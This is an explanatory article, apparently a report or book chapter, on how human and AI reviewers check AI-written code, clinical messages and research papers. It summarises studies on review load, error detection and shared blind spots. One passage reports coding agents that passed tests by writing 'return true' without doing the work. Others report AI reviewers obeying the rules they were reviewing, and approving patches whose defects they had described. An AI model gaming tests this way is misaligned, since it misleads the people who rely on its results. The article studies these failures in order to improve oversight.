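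| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers who used AI increased their output about 1.5 times compared with colleagues in the same months. The rest of the rise in output happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

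The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

People did more reviewing in total, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had about 310. Human reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

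Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developers' other work. Overall waiting times rose during 2025, then fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes skipped human review. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, since the reviewers had not become faster.

### Did the quality hold?

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, usually because those caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if less human review had let through many more serious faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

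This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes people would have caught, or the newer models may have made fewer. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts. In the Microsoft study described earlier, only about 14% of review comments concerned defects, so a company could lose many comments without letting through many more bugs.

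Reverts are still a weak measure of quality. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. People may revert fewer changes when an agent can write a repair in minutes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts also come later than the changes they undo, so they can look like a low share of all changes while output is growing quickly. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%.

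Some damage, such as duplicated code or a security flaw that nobody notices for years, rarely leads to a revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such damage. Their result shows that a company can cut back human review for several months without an obvious rise in breakages, but it doesn't show that the remaining review catches as much as before.

### How common is the pressure?

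*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers at Meta submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that each change had about twice as many lines. Together, these imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and reviewers in some large groups faced thousands of pending reviews. Meta had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so its output probably grew more than most companies' did, but reviewers at other companies have the same problem.

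The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people accounted for much of it. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but their work had received less review than other people's even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

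LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026, 325 of whom answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that their reviewers can't keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named reviewing capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It also reports that 38% said review had become slower since their teams adopted AI, while 25% said it had become faster.

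Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked another question, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The 82% figure is therefore hard to interpret, because respondents could have counted a quick look at the test results as manual review.

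Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. This finding is also commercially useful to a company that sells a separate AI reviewer, but the concern is reasonable, since an agent can repeat its own misreading when it reviews its own code.

### How a heavy load weakens review

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how this pressure affects reviewers by studying what software practitioners write about it. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to extract and sort the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then worked out by hand how the claims fit together, in a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links.

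According to this account, agents write more code, so each reviewer has more to read and starts skimming. Reviewers then catch fewer errors and learn less about the program, which makes the next change harder to review. Some developers instead spend more of their week reviewing. Many find this more tiring than programming, and they get less practice writing code, which would help them judge other people's code.

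Two features of AI-written code make the problem worse. It usually looks tidy, so reviewers check it less carefully. It also has no human author who can explain why it was written that way, so reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do before they can judge whether it does it.

Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, and teams that hold people responsible for what their agents produce tend to check it more carefully. AI tools can also strengthen review by taking over routine checks, which leaves people free to think about the design. But reviewers who look only at the design can gradually lose track of how the program works, even if they pay close attention.

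Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources over-represent outspoken early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. At the company that doubled its output, approvals without comment roughly doubled for each reviewer. This fits the idea that a heavier load leads to shallower review, though approving without comment is only indirect evidence of skimming.

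In Agarwal's own data from public projects, however, the share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. This may be because volunteers who run a public project can leave changes waiting, while employees with an output target have less freedom to do so.

### Editing a reply can take as long as writing it

Doctors face the same pressure from patients' online messages, which can take up 50 minutes of a clinician's day. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians at a large American hospital system. They trained AI models on most of them and set aside 2,000 to build tests. In the tests, a program compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have had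 to add and delete.

The best models would have reduced the editing by only about a quarter, roughly the same as using another clinician's reply as a draft (24%). Much of the editing therefore reflects differences in how doctors write, and a more accurate model wouldn't remove it unless it also learned each doctor's preferences.

Other differences matter more for patients. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's article on the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether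 she might be pregnant. To fix that draft, a doctor has to delete the advice and think of the missing question.

According to Dartmouth, physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than they would have spent writing one. The researchers inferred this from the amount of editing and didn't time anyone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who took part in the study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it.

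Researchers who have timed clinicians at work found small time savings or none. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the AI draft took a median of 74 seconds to write the reply, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, not a significant difference. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of messages may have differed in difficulty.

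*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an American study of 10,679 replies that also found longer reading times with AI drafts, and no change in the time doctors spent replying. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a New York University study, though reviewing and editing might offset this. Many clinicians in the studies covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* nevertheless felt less burdened, perhaps because a draft makes a reply easier to start.

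### Time saved against errors caught

Extra reading is worthwhile if it catches mistakes, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to write a letter and an AI drafts it instantly. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, Lijo's search curve, introduced earlier, gives the following results.

| Time spent checking | Time saved | Share of errors caught |
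|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 63% |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 80% |
| 10 minutes | None | 86% |

A doctor who wants to keep most of the time saved by having AI draft a letter has to accept that most errors will get through. Checking the draft closely enough to catch nearly all of them would take about as long as writing the letter, and the doctor's own letter could contain errors too.

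The trade-off is much easier when errors are quick to find. If errors took one minute to find instead of five, two minutes of checking would catch 86% of them and still save eight minutes. Lawyers are in roughly this position when checking for invented citations, but not when checking for missing precedents.

Organisations also influence the choice through what they measure. An engineer with a target for merged pull requests gets credit for time saved but not for errors caught. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Few companies seem to have the data to do this. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations tracked how much AI their developers used, but only 22% said theirs tracked the defects that reached users.

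### Rationing review and limiting submissions

One response is to focus human review on the code changes that could do the most harm. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, would send changes to payments, access permissions and database structure to an engineer responsible for that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that person's work to a human reviewer until their record improves. Uber has a tool that estimates the risk of each change and flags the risky ones for reviewers, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

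Rationing review can make it faster and more careful, but only if someone can tell in advance which changes are dangerous. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Even a one-line change to a shared function can break programs that the change's author has never seen. A company can test its risk ratings by having people review a random sample of the changes it rated as safe.

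Another response is to reduce the amount of work submitted for review. The open-source project curl makes a widely used tool for transferring data. In January 2026 it ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, to stop a flood of low-quality AI submissions. Removing the reward discourages people who submit AI-written reports without checking them, but it also discourages some who would have found real flaws.

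Companies can instead ask authors to do more before anyone else sees the work. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes Kaia Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The developers complained about the number of pull requests and about authors who hadn't read their own code. The remedies they rated most helpful all came before a human reviewer opened the pull request. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and studied discussions on Reddit. They found a similar shift, with some developers putting more effort into planning a task with the agent or turning repeated corrections into written guidance for later tasks.

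Many teams also give part of the reviewing to AI. Osmani has agents sort through incoming pull requests on his open-source projects and says this has changed how he spends his time. The developers in Newman's survey liked AI review and felt it made their own reviews faster and better, yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with their pull requests. AI review may save time on each change without reducing the backlog if the number of changes keeps rising. It can also replace human judgment without anyone deciding that it should. *The Pulse* reports developers' complaints that colleagues now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments.

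### Ending human code review

On 6 February 2026, a three-person team at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, announced that it had stopped reviewing code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* quotes the team's rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team also bans people from writing code. Its engineers write specifications, describe how customers would use the software and watch the test results, while AI agents do the rest.

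The team bases its argument on better models and cheaper testing. By late 2025, AI-written code had become reliable enough for the engineers to ask why people were still writing code. Agents had also made it affordable to build working copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team can test on these copies without paying for access to the real services or risking damage to them. It can run thousands of tests an hour, which cover more cases than a reviewer could check by reading the code.

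Early on, some of the team's agents passed tests without doing the work by writing `return true`, which reports success whatever happens. The engineers responded by writing detailed accounts of how a customer would use the software and hiding them from the coding agents. An AI judge then estimates how often the software would give the customer what they needed.

The hidden accounts make this kind of cheating much harder. Stanford Law School objects that AI both writes and judges the code, so the AI judging it may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. The people who write the accounts add some independent judgment, but only about situations they think of. In the earlier example of the clinic's cancellation page, the tests would expose the mistake only if somebody had described a patient cancelling late on the previous afternoon, though a human reviewer could easily miss the mistake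 too.

Another objection is that it is unclear who should answer for code that nobody has read. If faulty access software lets in an intruder, the responsibility could lie with the engineers, the company that sold it or the developer of the AI model. The LeadDev survey asked about a similar case, in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% said the person who requested the change was accountable, and 14% said the person who approved it was. Stanford Law School adds that customers have no accepted way to judge whether such testing is good enough, while their contracts disclaim liability in much the same words as before.

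The article's main concern is that engineers who stopped reading code years ago may be unable to understand or repair it when it fails, even if agents write better code than people. StrongDM's engineers could reply that agents will do the repairs too, which would be reasonable for most faults but less so for one that the agents had failed to recognise.

The article gives no defect rates for StrongDM's software, so readers can't tell from it whether the tests protect customers as well as human review would. How much that matters depends on the software. Osmani points out that a developer working alone on a program with no users faces a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. StrongDM sells security software, and a mistake in it can expose customers' systems.

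## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers now rarely approve buggy programs when the programs are short and have a clear written requirement. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models from different companies 1,036 small Python and Java programs, each with a description of what it should do, and asked whether the code matched the description. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

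The models also rejected some programs that were labelled correct. This false-alarm rate was 10.6% when the models gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. But many of those rejections turned out to be right. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the rejected programs and found that 79 programs labelled correct failed on some valid input, such as a number too large for the program to store. With the labels corrected, the false-alarm rate fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix. The true rates may be slightly higher, because Farrag mostly rechecked programs that a model had rejected.

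A developer can check the models' explanations. In one case, Claude Haiku traced a greatest common divisor function on the inputs 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same numbers, and proposed a correction that gave the right answer. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. Of their "fixes" to correct programs, 29% failed the tests or didn't run.

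If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a model that explains its verdicts would flag nearly all 10 and about five correct ones, so roughly a third of its objections would be wrong. A developer could check those 15 objections fairly quickly. But these were near-ideal conditions, whereas a real pull request is usually longer, depends on code elsewhere in the project, and often comes without a complete requirement.

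### Errors in research papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors, made by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure. Without these statements, a careful reader would wonder whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

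Litvak made the final set of errors deliberately subtle because the models had quickly mastered an easier first set. Catch rates for the mistakes psychologists really make could be higher or lower. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught the most errors tended to make the most comments. GPT-5.5 made about 50 comments on each paper.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often such comments are right. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

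The scientists considered 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer correct, compared with 79% for the weakest and 82% to 86% for the AI models. But when the AI models were right, their points were more often important. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's. The other two models were about level with the best human.

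AI reviewers can inspect code, which human reviewers often don't have time to do. When reviewing a paper about a method for simulating molecules, one AI reviewer read the submitted code, noticed that a central calculation could crash when the examples it used were too similar, and ran a small test to confirm it.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Kim and colleagues limited the AI models to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for people. They see this as a stricter test of the AI, but it may also have kept out the models' weaker points. The AI reviews also had a distinctive format, so the scientists could probably tell which reviews were written by AI.

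### Patches that have already passed the tests

The errors that matter most to a software team are the ones its tests don't catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used in its study of maintainers, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mostly on stronger tests. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code.

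Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Depending on the model and setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches. Opus, the strongest of the three, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. Some low-effort approvals involved very little checking, and every time a model skipped its reasoning stage, it approved the patch.

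About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, review by Opus at high effort would cut the residual error rate from 16.7% to 8.8%. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software has an AI model review every change, so they had no obvious reason to make AI review look weak.

Sometimes the models found the defect and approved the patch anyway. Of 290 approvals of wrong patches, 111 came with comments that described the defect, and another 64 came with comments that described part of it. Developers would have a chance to use these findings only if they read the comments as well as the verdict.

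Many of the approvals may have been reasonable. The stricter tests are based on the official fix, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported problem may not have required the behaviour the tests checked. An AI model made this judgment after the results were known, and it classified the requirement as clear for only six patches. Opus at high effort accepted one of those six. The 45% figure therefore probably overstates how often Opus approves a clear failure, but six patches are too few for a better estimate.

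### Concerns that depend on the project

AI reviewers do much worse when there is no test or written requirement to judge the text against. Many software projects now contain instruction files that tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 well-founded concerns that people had raised about changes to such files. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the full project. Codex raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

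About a third of the concerns human reviewers raised were that something was missing, and the best AI reviewer raised 27 of those 648. None of the three AI reviewers raised any of the 38 concerns about invented content. In one project, a person pointed out that the file referred to a directory that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the same file for its correct folder structure.

People also objected to rules that were pointless or that they didn't want agents to follow. Judging those rules requires a view of how the project should work, which the files may not contain. In several cases, the AI reviewer also obeyed the rules it was supposed to judge, because coding agents load a project's instruction file before they start work.

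Yang and colleagues counted a match only if the AI raised the same concern in the same direction, and they didn't measure how many of one person's concerns another person would have raised. In Kim's study of scientific papers, a second person raised only 26% of the first person's concerns. Some of the gap between people and AI on instruction files is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between reviewers. But the results for instruction files are still very low compared with a benchmark for ordinary code, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the known problems.

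### Finding what is missing

Fox and colleagues directly tested AI reviewers' trouble with omissions. They took medical notes that matched their transcripts and made copies with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI reviewer then compared each note with its transcript and rated it. Counting ties as half, they rated the faulty note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

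In practice, a reviewer has no accurate copy to compare a note against. When shown one note at a time, the version that flagged the most notes objected to 42% of those with an omission and 32% of the accurate ones. Fox and colleagues tried rewording the question, asking it eight times and using software to improve the prompt. These changes mostly made the reviewer flag more or fewer notes overall, without making it much better at telling notes with omissions from accurate ones.

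Their explanation is that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine. They therefore replaced the open question with a series of checks on named facts:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It doesn't see the note, so the gaps in the note can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes duplicates and anything the transcript doesn't support, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
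3. The reviewing model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

If a note omits a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the clinician gets a warning that names the allergy and can check it in seconds. Fox and colleagues found that flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many faulty notes as scoring each note by the share of facts it contained, at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact hardly changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for accurate notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

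A cheaper method does all this in one prompt, which tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt was produced by software that repeatedly rewrites prompts. It worked well only when the model could reason at sufficient length, but even then it cost about a tenth as much as the five-step method for a single note.

The table compares these results with those for code, using d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier.

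| Task | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in short programs, verdict only | 99% | 3.7% | 4.1 |
| Wrong Django patches, Opus at high effort | 55% | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Omissions in notes, open question | 42% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Omissions in notes, five-step method | 25% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Omissions in notes, single prompt | 37% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

Listing the facts helps considerably, and the two ways of doing it distinguish real errors from false alarms about equally well. The single prompt catches more because it flags problems more readily. Neither is close to reliable, though both do better on critical omissions. The five-step method catches 40% of these and the single prompt 59%. The clinicians in the earlier studies caught roughly a quarter to a half of omissions, but they reviewed different material.

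Both methods almost always miss the error when a fact is missing from one part of a note but still appears in another. For example, the examination section may omit a finding that the conclusion still relies on. The five-step method caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four.

Fox and colleagues built their test notes by listing the facts in each transcript, which could favour a reviewer that works the same way. To check for this, they showed a physician ten notes on which the five-step method and the best ordinary AI reviewer disagreed, without revealing which judgement came from which. The physician sided with the five-step method every time, but was one of the paper's authors.

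### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes a program and reviews it, a gap in its knowledge could both cause an error and keep the model from noticing it. Zietsman (2026), who argues that AI review needs a specification to check code against, tested this possibility in three small experiments. Each experiment used five functions, each containing one planted bug, and each reviewer examined every function five times.

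In the first experiment, Claude reviewed code that Claude had written, which contained textbook bugs such as stopping a count one step too early. It found all five bugs every time. The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five attempts. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line when bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five attempts, it raised a different concern and said the function was correct.

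The third experiment compared four reviewers. One of them, Amazon Q, runs on a Claude model that Amazon has adapted.

| Subject of the function | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
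| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. Claude missed the mistake and asserted, all five times, that the swapped figures were the official rule. Gemini caught it, so a reviewer from another company can help. But Codex, from OpenAI, caught and missed exactly the same bugs as Claude, while Amazon Q often missed bugs that Claude caught. In this tiny sample, a model's family was a poor guide to what it would miss. No model recognized the rule about diagnosis codes.

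Zietsman calls the results directional. They leave out the most worrying case, in which a model reviews a mistake that came from its own misunderstanding. The bugs were all planted, so the experiments can't show how often a model would overlook such a mistake.

Larger studies suggest that AI reviewers share some blind spots, but not all. In the study of Django patches, Opus at medium effort and the smaller Haiku at high effort both accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only about 13. The correlation between their misses is about 0.57, slightly above the range of 0.2 to 0.54 reported earlier for different AI reviewers of scientific papers. Some of this correlation may reflect patches that were hard to judge.

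Pooling Litvak's eleven systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems' misses had been independent, together they would have caught practically all of them. Running the same model three times found nothing new. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at the same setting, it never changed a verdict. A second review from a different model is therefore usually more useful than a second run of the same one.

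AI reviewers also overlap more than people do in the problems they find. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper and found that 21% of pairs from two different AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. The five-point limit probably pushed the models towards the same major issues, but three AI reviewers would still offer less variety than three people.

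### A person and an AI together

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in AI-written code. OpenAI intended it to help the people who rate answers for RLHF, the training on human approval discussed earlier. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

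The team therefore caught more errors than the contractors alone and raised fewer false alarms than the AI alone. It didn't catch noticeably more errors than the AI, which suggests that the contractors mainly weeded out false objections. Contractors may have less of this to do with today's models, at least on short programs, where Farrag found few false alarms.

In scientific reviewing, people and AI seem to complement each other more. Kim and colleagues found that 26% of the AI models' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. A single AI model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second person would. But three AI models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points, so replacing the whole panel with AI would lose about half of its criticisms. The AI models' most common mistakes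 came from not knowing a specialty's methods, losing track of long documents, and exaggerating minor problems.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this combination at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, 47% said the AI had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

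Yet only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The extra problems may often have been too minor to matter, or reviewers may already have made up their minds. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it can't show whether the conference made better decisions.

People and AI also look for different things in code. In the pull requests studied in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, AI reviewers mostly suggested improvements and pointed out defects, while people also asked questions, discussed testing and shared knowledge. These differences help only if people still review the code themselves after seeing the AI's comments.

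An experiment with 29 professional developers suggests that AI reviewers may not catch what people miss. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared developers who reviewed code unaided with others who started from a ChatGPT review or from one simulating an excellent automated review. The AI's comments strongly influenced where developers looked, and even the excellent review saved them no time. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that developers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere.

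A person who checks only what an AI reviewer flags could miss errors they would have found by searching all the code. As a rough example, suppose the AI catches 60% of errors and a person working alone catches 33%. If the person searches all the code and the two miss errors independently, together they catch about 73%. If the person checks only the AI's flags, together they catch at most 60%, and fewer if the person wrongly dismisses some flags.

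AI help can also create extra work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when the fixes were visible, even if nobody accepted them, because reviewers felt obliged to check them too. The delay disappeared when the tool's developers collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

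The experiment with 29 developers used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and developers may treat a stronger reviewer differently. They might learn to trust it where it is reliable and spend their time on the project's needs, or they might stop looking for errors altogether. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that measure whether AI helps reviewers focus on important problems or makes their reviews shallower. To settle the question, researchers would need to plant errors that the AI misses and count how many of them human reviewers still find.

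## What makes human review catch more?

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, so a change that helps with one cause may do nothing for another. For example, a question that makes people think again may help someone who trusts the AI too much, but it won't help a clinician who can't see the transcript. Every change also has a drawback, usually that it takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

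| Change to the review step | Cause of missed errors it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A question to answer before accepting | Trust in the machine | Interruptions |
| Forming one's own answer first | Trust in the machine, omissions | Doing some of the work again |
| Checklists | Not knowing what to look for | Less attention to anything not listed |
| Smaller changes | Attention that fades | Harder to see the whole |
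| Links to sources | Slow checking | Time to follow them |
| Marks on doubtful passages | Fluent prose | Less attention to unmarked text |
| Planted errors | Errors that rarely turn up | Reviewing time, and safeguards so that none escape |
| Machine checking | Too much to read | Writing a precise specification |

### Questions before accepting

Medicine and aviation have long used cognitive forcing functions, techniques that make people think before they act, such as naming an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In an experiment published in January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested two of them on AI-written plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show with their results.

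In one study, 214 people recruited online each reviewed a plan and the resulting draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans each had one planted error, which carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for tidying up meeting minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. The other two plans were sound. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the question assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

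One group of 45 had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 did both, and the remaining 60 only clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions judged most accurately whether the work contained an error and accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The group that answered the what-if question did worst on both measures. The differences between these two groups were statistically significant but small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so this comparison doesn't show that answering a question helps.

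A statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even the modest result. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group with no question. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The model reverses the order of all four groups, as well as which tasks people found easier, so it may be predicting wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the assumptions question would have raised accuracy from about 48% to 67%. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

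The questions added little to the workload, but participants were poor judges of which ones helped. They rated answering both questions as most helpful, although doing so didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A company that asked its staff which questions to use could easily choose the wrong ones.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest that a question might help because answering it often sent them back to source material they had skimmed or skipped. One person had read a draft without knowing where to start checking, then noticed that a step in the plan relied on information missing from the source. If returning to the source is the main benefit, asking "which line of the source supports this?" might work better than a general request to reflect.

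### Forming an answer first

A reviewer who decides on an answer before seeing the AI's can't be swayed by it while deciding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this approach, and also recommends having reviewers give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared simply explaining an AI's suggestion with several ways of making people think, such as asking for their decision before showing the suggestion. Making people think reduced their tendency to follow wrong suggestions, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

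*Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They had raised their threshold for accepting its advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Recording their findings first didn't lengthen the task.

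Those radiologists had to examine each image anyway, but a reviewer who wrote their own legal brief or program before reading the AI's would lose all the time the AI saved. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, makes this a general objection to human review. When AI does the analysis itself, a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out independently, so an organisation can't have both the full time saving and real oversight.

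The objection is strong for open-ended analysis but weaker for tasks such as legal citation, where checking is much easier than doing the work. A reviewer can also work out only part of the answer before seeing the AI's. For example, before opening an AI-drafted note, a doctor could jot down the diagnosis, any new drugs and the follow-up plan, then check that the note includes each one. That takes less than a minute and can help the doctor notice an omission, although the doctor could forget the same detail that the AI left out.

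### Checklists and smaller changes

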